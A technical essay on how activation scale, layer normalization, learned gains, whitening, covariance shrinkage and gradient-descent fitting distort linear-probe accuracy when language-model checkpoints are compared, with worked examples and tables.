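A linear probe on layer-normalized activations is a classifier on the centred activation whose threshold grows with σ. If the bias b is zero, dividing by σ changes no decision for given weights. It can still change the fitted weights, because long raw vectors produce larger scores and so affect the loss differently.

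The division can even make a property linearly readable when it wasn't before. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* with the points (0,0) and (1,1) in one class and (0,1) and (1,0) in the other, which no straight line separates. They rotate the points by 45 degrees and set every height to 0.5, which puts the first class at horizontal position 0 and the second at about −0.71 and 0.71. Dividing each point by its length then raises the first class to height 1 and the second to only 0.58, so a horizontal line separates them. One possible objection is that a probe after normalization no longer measures what is linearly readable in the activation itself, though the next block receives the result of the same division. The example also relies on a linear map chosen to suit the points before the division, whereas a probe has to use the model's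 activations as they are.

Without gain and shift, layer normalization and RMSNorm both give every vector an RMS of 1, and so a length of √d, at every checkpoint. The effective strength of an L2 penalty can still change, because a probe with an intercept responds to how activations vary around their average. If the average normalized vector has an RMS of m, the mean variance of the coordinates is 1 − m². If the average vector's share of the squared length, m², grows from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and a fixed L2 penalty acts five times as strongly.

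### Raw and normalized activations in GPT-2

Vigneaux and colleagues compared the two kinds of input directly on GPT-2, a small pre-layer-norm model. They used structural probes, which recover a sentence's grammatical tree, where each edge links two related words, such as a verb and its object. The probe is a matrix B that maps activations to 64 dimensions. Fitting brings the squared distance

‖B(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖²

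between words i and j close to the number of edges between them in the true tree. The predicted tree joins all the mapped words with the smallest total length, and the score is the share of true edges that it contains. (The shift β has no effect here even without an intercept, because it cancels in xᵢ − xⱼ.)

Layer normalization made little difference when probing for grammar in this model, even though it is the one operation that a linear probe cannot absorb. The best score on the development data was 0.7755 with raw activations and 0.7741 with normalized ones, a difference of about 50 edges out of some 34,000. Averaged over all the points where the researchers extracted activations, normalized activations scored 0.0050 lower. The gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the norms of the raw activations grow sharply.

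The experiment is weaker evidence about training curves because Vigneaux and colleagues' 26 "checkpoints" are places inside one trained model, such as the residual stream after each attention step. Their stated fitting objective has no penalty term, so the result cannot show how normalization interacts with a fixed λ. They fitted one probe at each place and did not measure how much the scores vary between fits, so differences as small as 0.0014 are hard to interpret.

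### With or without the learned gain

A researcher who normalizes has to decide whether to apply the model's own gain γ. With it, the probe receives exactly the vector that the next block multiplies by its weights. But the gain also reweights the probe penalty, by the same algebra as z-scoring. If z is the normalized activation without gain and wⱼ is the probe's resulting weight on zⱼ, the L2 penalty equals

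λ Σ wⱼ²/γⱼ².

Halving a coordinate's gain therefore quadruples the penalty on using it.

Gains change while a model trains. In McClendon and colleagues' small model, the gain of the coordinate with the massive activation fell from about 1.0 to 0.69, which makes the penalty on that coordinate 2.1 times as strong. The typical gain in the same layer was about 1.25 by the end, so the penalty on the massive coordinate was 3.3 times the typical one. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one coordinate's gain fell as low as 0.004 while most stayed near 1. The penalty at that gain is 62,500 times the penalty at a gain of 1, although the coordinate's very large values offset much of the effect.

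A small gain doesn't by itself show that the next block relies little on a coordinate, so it can't justify this reweighting. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* that the next linear map can absorb the gain, because W(γ ⊙ z) = (W diag(γ))z. If a coordinate's gain doubles and the weights that read it halve, the model computes the same function, but the probe penalty on that coordinate falls to a quarter.

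The size of the gains also depends on how developers train the model. Wang and colleagues report that the code for OLMo, nanoGPT and Qwen differs in whether it applies weight decay to gains, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose gains start at 1 and are exempt from decay. In Wang and colleagues' simplified setting, the gains of a pre-layer-norm model grow without limit unless weight decay limits them. A probe that includes the gain could therefore show a trend caused only by the choice of whether to decay gains.

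Applying a gain also requires choosing which one, because each GPT-2 block has its own gains, one for the normalization before the attention step and another for the normalization before the feed-forward step. Leaving out the gain is the better default for comparing checkpoints with a penalized probe. Including it makes sense when studying what a particular block receives. If the researcher z-scores after normalizing, the choice doesn't matter, because z-scoring cancels any nonzero gain and any shift.

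### When one coordinate grows

The main objection to layer normalization is that one very large coordinate shrinks all the others. If an activation has 1,000 coordinates of RMS 1 and one of them grows to size a, the RMS of the whole vector becomes about √(1 + a²/1,000), and normalization divides every coordinate by it. The last column of the table is calculated for a ridge penalty of λ = 0.5, with the loss averaged over examples, on an ordinary coordinate whose variance was 1 before the growth. The calculation assumes that the large coordinate has the same size at every token and the coordinates are uncorrelated.

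| Size of the largest coordinate | Shrinkage of the others | Strength of a fixed L2 penalty on the others | Share of an ordinary coordinate's contribution left by the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1 | 67% |
| 10 | 1.05-fold | 1.1 | 65% |
| 100 | 3.3-fold | 11 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 32-fold | 1,000 | 0.2% |

A large coordinate does little harm until its size approaches √d, about 32 here. Beyond that, the penalty on the other coordinates grows with the square of the large coordinate's size.

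This distortion is the opposite of the one on raw activations. With raw activations, a fixed penalty becomes weaker on the coordinates that grow and stays the same on the rest. After normalization, growth in one coordinate makes the penalty stronger on all the others. The same growth during training can therefore cause a false rise in a curve from raw activations and a false decline in a curve from normalized ones.

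Massive activations usually affect only a few tokens, but Qiu and colleagues describe a more widespread outlier, the residual sink, which is a fixed coordinate with unusually large values at most tokens. They found residual sinks in all four large models they examined, including Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3. In a 24-billion-parameter model they trained, the outliers grew quickly early in training and declined as the learning rate fell. If these outliers dominate the RMS, a normalized probe with a fixed penalty could lose accuracy early in training and recover later without any change in the probed property.

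Qiu and colleagues also give the best reply to the objection. They propose that outliers serve to shrink the other coordinates. When they replaced the normalization layers of a 2-billion-parameter model with a function that treats each coordinate separately, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 73, but the final training loss rose by 0.259, even with the best of several learning rates. When they kept normalization and capped activations at 1,000, the loss rose by 0.006, and with a cap of 100 training failed. If they are right, the next block is supposed to receive the shrunken coordinates, and a probe that reads them is reading what the model uses. This supports normalizing the probe's input, but it is a weak argument for a fixed λ, because the next block can learn large weights to read a shrunken coordinate and a fixed penalty discourages the probe from doing the same.

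### Remedies and their costs

If only a few tokens have very large coordinates, the researcher can leave those tokens out. Dropping the first token of every text isn't enough, because McClendon and colleagues found that the position of the sink varies between training runs. The researcher has to look for affected tokens at every checkpoint and exclude the same ones throughout, or the dataset will change between checkpoints. Excluding tokens also loses any property that the model stores at those positions, such as information about a whole sentence held at its full stop, and it doesn't help with residual sinks, which affect most tokens.

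If a residual sink's large coordinate shrinks the others by the same factor at every token, z-scoring after layer normalization restores them exactly. But this brings back the drawbacks of z-scoring, such as amplified noise in coordinates that barely vary. It also fails if the large coordinate appears only at some tokens, because z-scoring applies the same divisor to every token. With the numbers above and a coordinate of size 100 at a tenth of the tokens, the ordinary coordinates at those tokens remain 3.3 times smaller than elsewhere.

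A simpler correction works when the large coordinate is nearly constant over the dataset. Subtracting each coordinate's mean after normalization removes most of the large coordinate, and dividing everything by the remaining RMS returns the others to their usual scale. This preserves the relative sizes of the coordinates and needs only one divisor. But if the large coordinate varies a lot between tokens, it still dominates the RMS and the others stay small.

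### Averaging over tokens

Many probes classify a whole text from the average of its token activations. The order of averaging and normalizing matters because averaging first lets the longest vectors dominate. If one token in a hundred has a vector 1,000 times as long as the others, the average points almost exactly along that vector, and normalizing afterwards cannot restore the contribution of the other 99.

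Normalizing before averaging gives every token's activation vector the same length. It also fits the argument from the architecture better, because an attention head applies a linear map to each token's normalized activation and takes a weighted average of the results. With equal weights, the head's output is a linear function of the average normalized activation, which is the vector the probe would take as input.

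Averaging layer-normalized activations over tokens gives a vector whose length is not fixed, because activations that point in different directions partly cancel. If 100 normalized activations point in unrelated directions, their average has an RMS of only 0.1, and a fixed L2 penalty acts 100 times as strongly as on single tokens. Tokens in a real text share some directions, so the effect is smaller, but the amount they share can change during training. The researcher therefore has to rescale or z-score the averaged vectors at each checkpoint, or tune λ.

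Normalizing before averaging also removes the extra weight that longer vectors carry in the average, which can hurt the probe if longer vectors belong to more informative tokens. In *Elucidating the Role of Feature Normalization in IJEPA*, Colton (2025) argues that they do in image models, where each token is a patch of the image. He replaced the layer normalization at the output of such a model with a function that better preserves relative lengths, and the accuracy of a linear probe on averaged activations rose from 38.0% to 42.7%. He made this change before training the model, so the gain may come from better training and doesn't show how much normalization lowers a probe's accuracy on a finished model. Fitting one probe with normalization before averaging and another with normalization after, both on the same trained model, would measure that directly.

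## The case for whitening and discriminant probes

Z-scoring removes differences in scale between coordinates, and layer normalization removes differences in scale between tokens, but neither removes changes in how the coordinates are correlated. A more thorough approach is to choose a probe whose predictions, and therefore accuracy, do not change if training only rescales or mixes the coordinates.

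Supporters can argue that the coordinates of activation space are partly arbitrary. If training changes an activation x to Ax, where A is any invertible matrix, and changes the weight matrix W that reads it to WA⁻¹, the output is still Wx. A measure of what is linearly readable should therefore give the same result for x and Ax.

### How each probe responds to a change of coordinates

Suppose training replaces every activation x with Ax. The difference between the class means changes from δ to Aδ, and the within-class covariance from Σ to AΣAᵀ. The discriminant direction, which was Σ⁻¹δ, becomes

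(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Aδ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹δ.

The probe's score for the new activation Ax is (Σ⁻¹δ)ᵀA⁻¹Ax = (Σ⁻¹δ)·x, which is the old score. A threshold halfway between the class means also stays the same. An unpenalized discriminant probe therefore makes the same predictions after any invertible linear change of coordinates, whether it multiplies everything by c, rescales each coordinate separately or mixes coordinates. The result also holds for means and covariances estimated from a sample, as long as the estimated covariance is invertible.

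The mean-difference probe is less robust. Its score after the change is (Aδ)·(Ax) = δᵀAᵀAx. If A multiplies every coordinate by c, every score is multiplied by c² and the direction stays the same. But if A multiplies each coordinate j by its own factor sⱼ, the weight on that coordinate, in the old units, is multiplied by sⱼ².

The mean-difference probe has no λ, but rescaling can still change its accuracy unless every coordinate is scaled by the same factor. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the probe's accuracy is 70.2%. Shrinking the second coordinate tenfold raises it to 86.5%, although the best possible accuracy is 86.8% in both cases.

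The derivation for the discriminant requires the same matrix A for every example, so scale changes that differ between tokens can still alter its predictions.

### Whitening as a penalty on the score's variance

Whitening multiplies each centred activation by Σ^(−1/2). Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, point out that the discriminant is the mean-difference probe applied to whitened activations. The mean difference after whitening is Σ^(−1/2)δ, and expressing that direction in raw coordinates multiplies it by Σ^(−1/2) again, giving Σ^(−1)δ.

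A researcher can also whiten and then fit an ordinary probe with an L2 penalty. If u holds the weights on the whitened activations, the weights on the raw ones are w = Σ^(−1/2)u, so

λ‖u‖² = λ wᵀΣw.

The penalty depends on wᵀΣw, the variance of the probe's score w·x over the dataset, so changing units or mixing coordinates does not alter it. After z-scoring, the penalty instead sums the variances of the coordinates' separate contributions to the score and ignores their correlations.

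The whitened penalty corresponds to Zellner's g-prior in Bayesian statistics. Before any labels are observed, this prior gives the weights of a regression a Gaussian distribution with covariance gσ²(XᵀX)⁻¹, where X holds the centred activations, σ² is the variance of the label noise, and g sets the width of the prior. With a loss averaged over examples, the most probable weights under this prior are those of the whitened ridge probe with λ = 1/g. The g-prior is an assumption about the size of the predictions, unlike an ordinary L2 penalty, which is an assumption about the size of the weights and so depends on units.

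The drawback of this invariance is that the penalty may no longer protect the probe against overfitting. If the whitening covariance comes from the fitting examples themselves, the penalized regression weights equal the unpenalized ones divided by 1 + λ. With balanced classes, λ therefore doesn't change any decisions and can't distort the accuracy curve. Researchers can restore some protection by estimating the covariance from a much larger unlabelled set, because the penalty then counteracts chance patterns in the labelled sample's own covariance.

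### A correlated pair of features

A small example shows why z-scoring alone leaves the result dependent on λ. Take two features with a within-class variance of 1 each and a within-class correlation of 0.9. The class means differ by 1 in the first feature and are equal in the second. (Full z-scoring would also divide the first feature by about 1.12, because its total variance includes the distance between the classes, but this changes none of the accuracies below.)

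The second feature carries no information about the class by itself, but it rises and falls with the first, so subtracting it removes much of the first feature's noise. The table uses the same squared-error probe as the earlier examples, with known covariances and equally common classes.

| Probe | Weight on feature 2 relative to feature 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminant (no penalty) | −0.90 | 87.4% |
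| L2 penalty, λ = 0.1 | −0.82 | 87.0% |
| L2 penalty, λ = 1 | −0.45 | 78.8% |
| L2 penalty, λ = 10 | −0.08 | 70.5% |
| Mean difference | 0 | 69.1% |

After whitening, all five rows would show 87.4%. Without whitening, the penalty discourages subtracting feature 2 from feature 1, because this useful direction has little variance and using it requires large weights.

The dependence on λ also affects trends across checkpoints. If the correlation rises from 0.9 to 0.99 between two checkpoints, the discriminant's accuracy rises from 87% to almost 100%, while the accuracy of the z-scored probe with λ = 1 rises only from 79% to 83%. The property has become easier to read with a linear probe, but the fixed penalty hides most of the improvement.

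### The cost of estimating the covariance

These results assume a known covariance, and inverting an estimated one magnifies its errors. Ledoit and Wolf (2004) explain in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* that the smallest eigenvalues of a sample covariance are biased downwards and the largest upwards. When all true variances are 1 and there are twice as many examples as dimensions, the sample eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9. The discriminant divides by these eigenvalues, so sampling error alone leads it to give some directions about 34 times as much weight as others.

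The effect on accuracy follows from a standard approximation for Gaussian classes in high dimensions. Let Δ be the distance between the class means in standard deviations along the best direction, d the number of coordinates and n the number of fitting examples, half from each class. The discriminant's accuracy is about

Φ( (Δ/2) / √[(1 + 4d/(nΔ²)) · n/(n − d)] ).

The first factor under the root comes from errors in the class means, and the second, n/(n − d), comes from errors in the covariance. The mean-difference probe avoids the second factor. The table compares the two probes for d = 1,000 and Δ = 4 when the true covariance is the identity, which is the best case for the mean-difference probe. The highest possible accuracy is 97.7%.

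| Fitting examples | Mean difference | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 96.5% | 71% |
| 2,000 | 97.0% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 97.6% | 97.0% |

With 1,100 examples the discriminant wastes most of the information. The resulting loss of accuracy depends only on d, n and Δ, so a change in activation scale cannot make it drift between checkpoints. But a probe that scores 71% on a property that is readable at 98% is a poor one even if its error is stable. Small differences in sample size also affect accuracy a lot when n is close to d, so n must be the same at every checkpoint.

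Whitening also removes the advantage of high-variance directions, which seemed to help sentiment probes with moderate numbers of labels in experiments by Njaradi and colleagues. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a related problem in detecting inputs unlike a model's training data, where whitening weakens a useful signal concentrated in high-variance directions and regularizing the covariance can only partly repair this.

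### Fewer examples than dimensions

Most probing studies have fewer labelled examples than coordinates. The within-class covariance of n examples in two classes then has at most n − 2 directions with nonzero variance, so it has no inverse.

When there are no more fitting examples than coordinates, no formula can produce a useful probe that is completely invariant to changes of coordinates. Consider a test activation that is not an exact combination of the fitting examples. For any other such point, some invertible linear map, together with a shift, moves the test activation there and leaves every fitting example in place. A probe that ignores all changes of coordinates must therefore give the same answer at every such point, which makes it useless. The researcher has to bring in more data, such as unlabelled activations for estimating the covariance, or give up some of the invariance.

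The usual compromise is to add a constant λ to every variance, which gives the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ. An L2 penalty produces the same family of directions, from the discriminant to the mean difference, so the effect of a fixed λ again depends on the scale of the activations. Making λ proportional to the average within-class variance, τ, avoids this problem, because multiplying the activations by c multiplies both Σ and τ by c².

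Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied one middle layer in each of three finished models and found that τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Setting λ = 1 would therefore give about 100τ in LLaMA, close to the mean difference, and less than a thousandth of τ in Gemma, close to the unregularized end of the family. For this reason, they express λ in multiples of τ.

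Ledoit and Wolf's method chooses the constant automatically. It replaces the sample covariance S with

(1 − s)S + s·m·I,

where m is the average of the sample variances and s is a weight between 0 and 1. Scikit-learn's *sklearn.covariance.LedoitWolf* uses the same formula. The best s is the expected squared error of S divided by its expected squared distance from m·I, so the method shrinks a noisy estimate more than a precise one. Multiplying the activations by c multiplies both quantities by c⁴ and leaves s unchanged. The resulting probe is immune to a common factor, and choosing s requires no validation labels.

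Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage chooses its weight to minimize the error of the covariance matrix, which does not directly optimize classification, as *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Gradient Optimization* (2025) notes. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compares ways of inverting the covariance in a detector of harmful intent, scored by F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the raw inverse scored 61.3, a fixed constant of 0.01 scored 86.0, and Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage scored 86.3, so the large gain came from regularizing at all. The paper claims that Ledoit–Wolf has a particular advantage when data are scarce, but in its own results for that case the fixed constant scored higher, at 81.7 against 79.6. The reason to prefer a constant that scales with the average variance is to keep checkpoints comparable, which this experiment did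 not test.

Shrinking towards m·I does not protect against coordinates that grow by different factors. One very large coordinate raises the average variance, and with it the penalty on all the others, much as it does after layer normalization. One can z-score first and then apply shrinkage, or shrink towards the sample covariance's diagonal, as *Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (2025) does for language-model activations. With a fixed shrinkage weight, shrinking towards the diagonal makes the probe unaffected by rescaling each coordinate separately, though the probe still depends on how the coordinates are mixed.

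### What happens when low-variance directions are cut off

Instead of adding a constant, a researcher can drop the directions with the smallest variances and invert the covariance only on the rest. This removes the noisiest part of the inverse but can also remove signal. In the correlated example, the within-class variance is 1.9 along one direction (feature 1 plus feature 2) and 0.1 along the other (feature 1 minus feature 2). Dropping the second direction reduces accuracy from 87% to 60%. The accuracy curve also jumps if the variance of a property's direction crosses the cutoff during training. The cutoff should be relative to the overall variance, since a fixed threshold keeps more directions as the activations grow.

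Two natural treatments of directions with exactly zero estimated variance give opposite results. Sadeghi and Becker show that letting λ shrink towards zero leaves only the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations. A truncated inverse (the pseudo-inverse) discards that part and keeps the rest. The estimated variance in these directions is usually zero only because there are few examples, so neither extreme is very reliable.

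*Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (Qu, 2026) analyses a family of discriminant methods that build their directions from combinations of the fitting examples, with the same number of examples per class. In these methods, truncation removes the entire subspace that contains the differences between classes, so accuracy depended on rounding error. Running the same computation with a different number of processor threads changed accuracy by up to 12 percentage points, and by up to 57 for a variant whose target matrix is exactly zero. Replacing truncation with a small constant removed the dependence on thread count, and the regularized method beat the best of the original ones in 45 of 48 settings.

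### Total or within-class covariance

A researcher can compute the covariance within the classes or over all examples together. With two classes, the choice makes no difference to an unpenalized discriminant probe. The total covariance is Σ + π(1 − π)δδᵀ, where π is the share of one class, and the extra term changes the length of the discriminant weights but not their direction. This follows from the matrix identity used to derive the ridge direction, and it still holds when the same λI is added to both covariances.

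The choice between total and within-class variance matters when λ depends on the data. The average total variance includes the distance between the class means, so a λ proportional to it grows as the property becomes more pronounced. The average within-class variance excludes that distance, which makes it a better reference for comparing checkpoints.

Estimating the total covariance requires no labels, so a researcher can use many thousands of unlabelled tokens. But multiplying its inverse by a mean difference estimated from a small labelled sample is risky. The total covariance includes the variation due to the class difference, so its inverse shrinks the true difference but leaves most of the random error in the estimate. With 1,000 coordinates, 2,000 labelled examples and Δ = 4, a probe using the exact total covariance would score about 84%, compared with 97% for one using the exact within-class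 covariance. It is safer to use a total covariance from unlabelled data for the whitened penalty, with a moderate λ.

### Comparisons on truth probes

Much of the direct evidence on language models comes from probes that separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark fitted probes to LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They compared logistic regression, the method of Burns and colleagues, which needs no labels, and mean-difference probes, which they call "mass-mean" probes. For the mean-difference probes, they used the discriminant version with Σ⁻¹ when the test statements came from the same dataset as the fitting statements, and the plain mean difference otherwise.

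On datasets the probes were not fitted to, the mean difference did worse than the other two methods in the 7B model and about as well in the larger ones. Marks and Tegmark also added each probe's direction to the activations and measured how far the model's true/false answers moved, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements as it normally treats true ones, or the reverse. For probes fitted to the city statements in the 13B model, logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19 in these two cases, and the mean difference scored 0.77 and 0.90. In the 70B model the gap nearly vanished, with 0.55 and 0.99 for logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 for the mean difference. These results support using the mean difference to change a model's output, but they do not show that it is the best measure of how readable a property is.

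The post *How well do truth probes generalise?* compared eight probe algorithms on 18 datasets, using activations from Llama-2-13b-chat and 400 fitting questions per probe. The best one, a mean-difference probe, reached on average 92.8% of the accuracy of probes fitted directly to each test dataset. The discriminant did well on the dataset it was fitted to but generalized significantly worse than the other algorithms. One of the *Geometry of Truth* researchers replied that they had seen the same pattern.

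The reason may be that correlations between features change in new texts. In the correlated example, the discriminant subtracts feature 2 because it moves with feature 1 in the fitting data. If new texts lack this correlation, the subtraction only adds noise, and accuracy falls from 87% to 64%, below the mean difference's 69%. Estimation error is another possible cause, since the model's activations have 5,120 coordinates and the post mentions no shrinkage. For a training curve, refitting the discriminant at every checkpoint lets it adapt to new correlations, which a frozen discriminant can't do.

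*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also compares probes for true and false statements. Logistic regression and a linear support vector classifier were the most accurate. The mean difference was less accurate but still reasonable.

A logistic probe's direction approaches the mean difference under a very heavy L2 penalty, so if the mean difference beats the probe, the penalty was probably too weak. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) instead proposes the mean difference as an unregularized reference that isolates whether the penalty helps or hinders.

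### Results along the whole family

Sadeghi and Becker compared probes ranging from the discriminant to the mean difference. They computed (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ for 13 values of λ, from a thousandth of τ to a thousand times τ, and also tested the mean difference itself. They tested the probes on truthfulness, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and on sentiment, using Yelp reviews. They scored the probes by AUROC, the ranking measure used in the EEG study, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

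In all six combinations of model and property, the best results came near λ = τ, with AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. The mean difference reached only 0.60 to 0.89. This gap is much larger than the one Marks and Tegmark found in their bigger models. Correcting for covariance probably helps more here because reviews and free-form answers vary in many ways unrelated to the label, whereas the statements Marks and Tegmark wrote had little other variation.

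The directions that best steered the model's output were closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect when both had the same side effect on unrelated text. This agrees with the results of the earlier interventions and strengthens the case for choosing a probe by its purpose.

The best λ can differ between datasets even when it is expressed in multiples of τ. When Sadeghi and Becker shortened the reviews to 24 words and added a closing phrase, the best λ for sentiment in LLaMA rose from 3τ to 32τ. A change in the shape of the activations during training could also change the best multiple, so a fixed multiple still needs to be checked against larger and smaller values.

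Qu's comparison shows that the ranking of probe types can depend heavily on the representation. It used frozen text embeddings (one vector per text) from three models, with two to ten labelled examples per class. One baseline was a nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class with the closest mean, so with two classes it is a mean-difference probe. On E5-Mistral, an embedding model built from a language model, the discriminant with Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage beat both this classifier and a tuned logistic probe in all 16 settings, but on BGE-large it lost to nearest centroid in all 16. The table gives accuracies for sorting bank customers' questions into 77 classes, with five examples per class.

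| Probe | BGE-large | E5-Mistral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned logistic probe | 85.4% | 72.0% | 13.4 points |
| Nearest centroid | 84.6% | 60.2% | 24.4 points |
| Discriminant with shrinkage | 82.1% | 76.0% | 6.1 points |

BGE-large leads with all three probes, but its lead varies fourfold between them. Reducing the E5-Mistral embeddings to BGE-large's 1,024 dimensions barely changed the discriminant's advantage over the logistic probe, so the number of dimensions does not explain the difference. If two checkpoints of a model differed this much in geometry, how much the model appeared to have learned would depend heavily on the probe.

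None of these comparisons of probe types varied the training checkpoint. Marks and Tegmark varied model size, and both Qu and Sadeghi and Becker compared finished models from different families. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, did follow a truth encoding through training, in a one-layer toy transformer. The network memorized individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. They aimed to explain how the encoding arises, but a late rise in linear separability needs checking with more than one type of probe.

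## Whether the fitting algorithm matters: closed-form and gradient-trained probes

Activation scale can affect a probe through the fitting algorithm as well as through the penalty. The arguments so far have assumed that fitting finds the exact minimum of the objective. Under that assumption, a researcher can remove the effect of scale by dropping the penalty, or by multiplying it by c² whenever the activations grow by a factor of c. But many researchers fit probes with a fixed number of small gradient descent steps, as in neural network training. This can stop well short of the minimum, by an amount that depends on the scale of the activations.

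When an objective has a single minimum and the algorithm reaches it, the choice of algorithm does not affect the fitted probe. Scale matters again when the fit stops early or the objective has no single minimum, both of which are common in probing.

### Closed-form ridge regression

Ridge regression involves no steps, because its weights solve a system of linear equations,

(S + λI) w = r

where S is the covariance matrix of the activations over all examples and r holds the covariance of each coordinate with the label. There is no learning rate, starting point or stopping rule through which scale could return, so multiplying λ by c² keeps the predictions exactly equal when the activations grow by a factor c.

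Only rounding error can break the equality. Computers store numbers in binary, so multiplying by a power of two introduces no rounding unless a number leaves the representable range. The sensitivity of the solution to rounding depends on the ratio (v_max + λ)/(v_min + λ), where v_max and v_min are the largest and smallest variances along the principal components. This ratio stays constant if λ scales with c², but it can be very large when λ is very small, so solving the system in 64-bit arithmetic is safer.

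A closed-form probe with 4,096 coordinates and a few thousand labels takes seconds to fit. Gradient methods are more useful when the activations do not fit in memory or the loss has no closed-form solution, as with logistic regression on a million images.

### Gradient descent without a penalty

Gradient descent usually starts a probe at zero weights and repeatedly subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. Take half the average squared error as the loss, with centred activations and no penalty. Along a principal component with variance v, let a be the current weight and a* the weight at the minimum. The gradient is v(a − a*), so each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηv. After t steps the weight is

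a_t = (1 − (1 − ηv)ᵗ) a*.

The table gives the share of a* that the probe reaches with η = 0.01 and t = 500, the share under ridge regression with λ = 1/(ηt) = 0.2, and the number of steps gradient descent would need to match that ridge share.

| Variance v | Gradient descent, 500 steps | Ridge, λ = 0.2 | Steps to match ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 5% | 488 |
| 0.1 | 39% | 33% | 405 |
| 1 | 99% | 83% | 178 |
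| 10 | 100% | 98% | 37 |
| above 200 | diverges | over 99.9% | none |

Stopping after 500 steps therefore acts like a penalty, although the objective contains none. When ηvt is small, the probe's weight reaches about ηvt times its least-squares value, the same as under ridge regression with λ = 1/(ηt). The two methods differ most at intermediate variances, where early stopping leaves larger weights than ridge regression, by a factor of at most about 1.3 when the steps are small.

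*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves a general form of this correspondence for infinitely small steps. When the elapsed time, which corresponds to ηt, is set to 1/λ, the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. This holds at every stopping time, with very weak assumptions about the data. A similar bound holds for predictions, averaged over possible true weights. The result supports treating 1/(ηt) as an effective penalty, but a factor of 1.69 still allows visible differences in accuracy.

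An exact match would require a different stopping time for each direction, as the last column of the table suggests. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) derives these times and presents them for comparison, not as advice for fitting. It also shows that a single step can reproduce the ridge solution if each direction has its own step size, which is 1/(v + λ) in the notation used here.

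Multiplying the activations by c turns every v into c²v. With η and t fixed, the implied penalty in the original units becomes 1/(ηtc²), so it shrinks by a factor of c², just as an explicit L2 penalty does. The next table shows the results of 500 gradient steps with η = 0.01 on the two-coordinate example from the first section, where the best possible accuracy is 86.8%.

| Scale c | Implied penalty 1/(ηtc²) | Accuracy |
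|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 70.7% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 76.0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 86.7% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 86.8% |
| 10 | none | diverges |

The false rise in accuracy remains without the penalty. Dividing the learning rate by c² removes it, because every product ηv then stays the same. If the algorithm also fits an intercept, the intercept keeps its old learning rate. Choosing the learning rate on validation data at every checkpoint has much the same effect as tuning λ.

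### Slow directions, offsets and starting weights

Even with a tuned learning rate, gradient descent fits low-variance directions more slowly than high-variance ones. The rate must stay below 2/v_max to avoid divergence, so a direction with variance v needs at least about v_max/(2v) steps to get 63% of the way to its final weight. If v_max is 10,000 times v, that means 5,000 steps. Rescaling all activations by the same factor doesn't change the ratio of v_max to v, so it doesn't change the number of steps. Whitening makes all the variances equal, so a single step of size 1 reaches the minimum of the squared loss.

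Z-scoring helps to the extent that the slow directions are individual coordinates. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) analyses gradient descent from zero weights with a separate step size for every feature. Dividing coordinate j by its standard deviation s_j has the same effect as changing its step size from η to η/s_j². So z-scoring changes a gradient-trained probe even without a penalty, but it doesn't change the predictions of fully converged, unpenalized linear regression as long as there are more examples than coordinates.

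Constant offsets also matter more for gradient-trained probes than for closed-form ones. An unpenalized intercept absorbs them at the minimum, but the speed of gradient descent depends on the raw mean square of each coordinate, which includes its mean. For example, a coordinate that equals 100 for every example carries no information, but training diverges unless the learning rate is below about 0.0002. At that rate, the weight along a direction with variance 1 takes about 5,000 steps to cover 63% of the distance to its final value. Since several language models have large, nearly constant coordinates, researchers who fit probes by gradient descent should at least centre the activations.

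Activation scale can also affect a gradient-trained probe through its starting weights. PyTorch starts a linear layer with d inputs at random weights between −1/√d and 1/√d. With centred, uncorrelated activations of RMS s, the initial scores have a standard deviation of about 0.58s, so tenfold larger activations start with tenfold larger random scores. Gradient descent quickly removes this noise from high-variance directions, but in a direction where the probe has moved only 5% of the way to the optimum, 95% of the random starting weight remains. Starting at zero avoids the problem and has no drawback, because a linear probe has no hidden layers that need different starting weights.

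### Adam and the size of its steps

Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. The update is

w ← w − η m/(√q + ε)

where m is a running average of the gradient, q is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If activations grow by a factor c while the scores stay the same, both m and √q grow by c and the step hardly changes. The score w·x still changes c times as fast, because each weight now multiplies a larger activation. Under plain gradient descent the score would change c² times as fast, since the step grows too.

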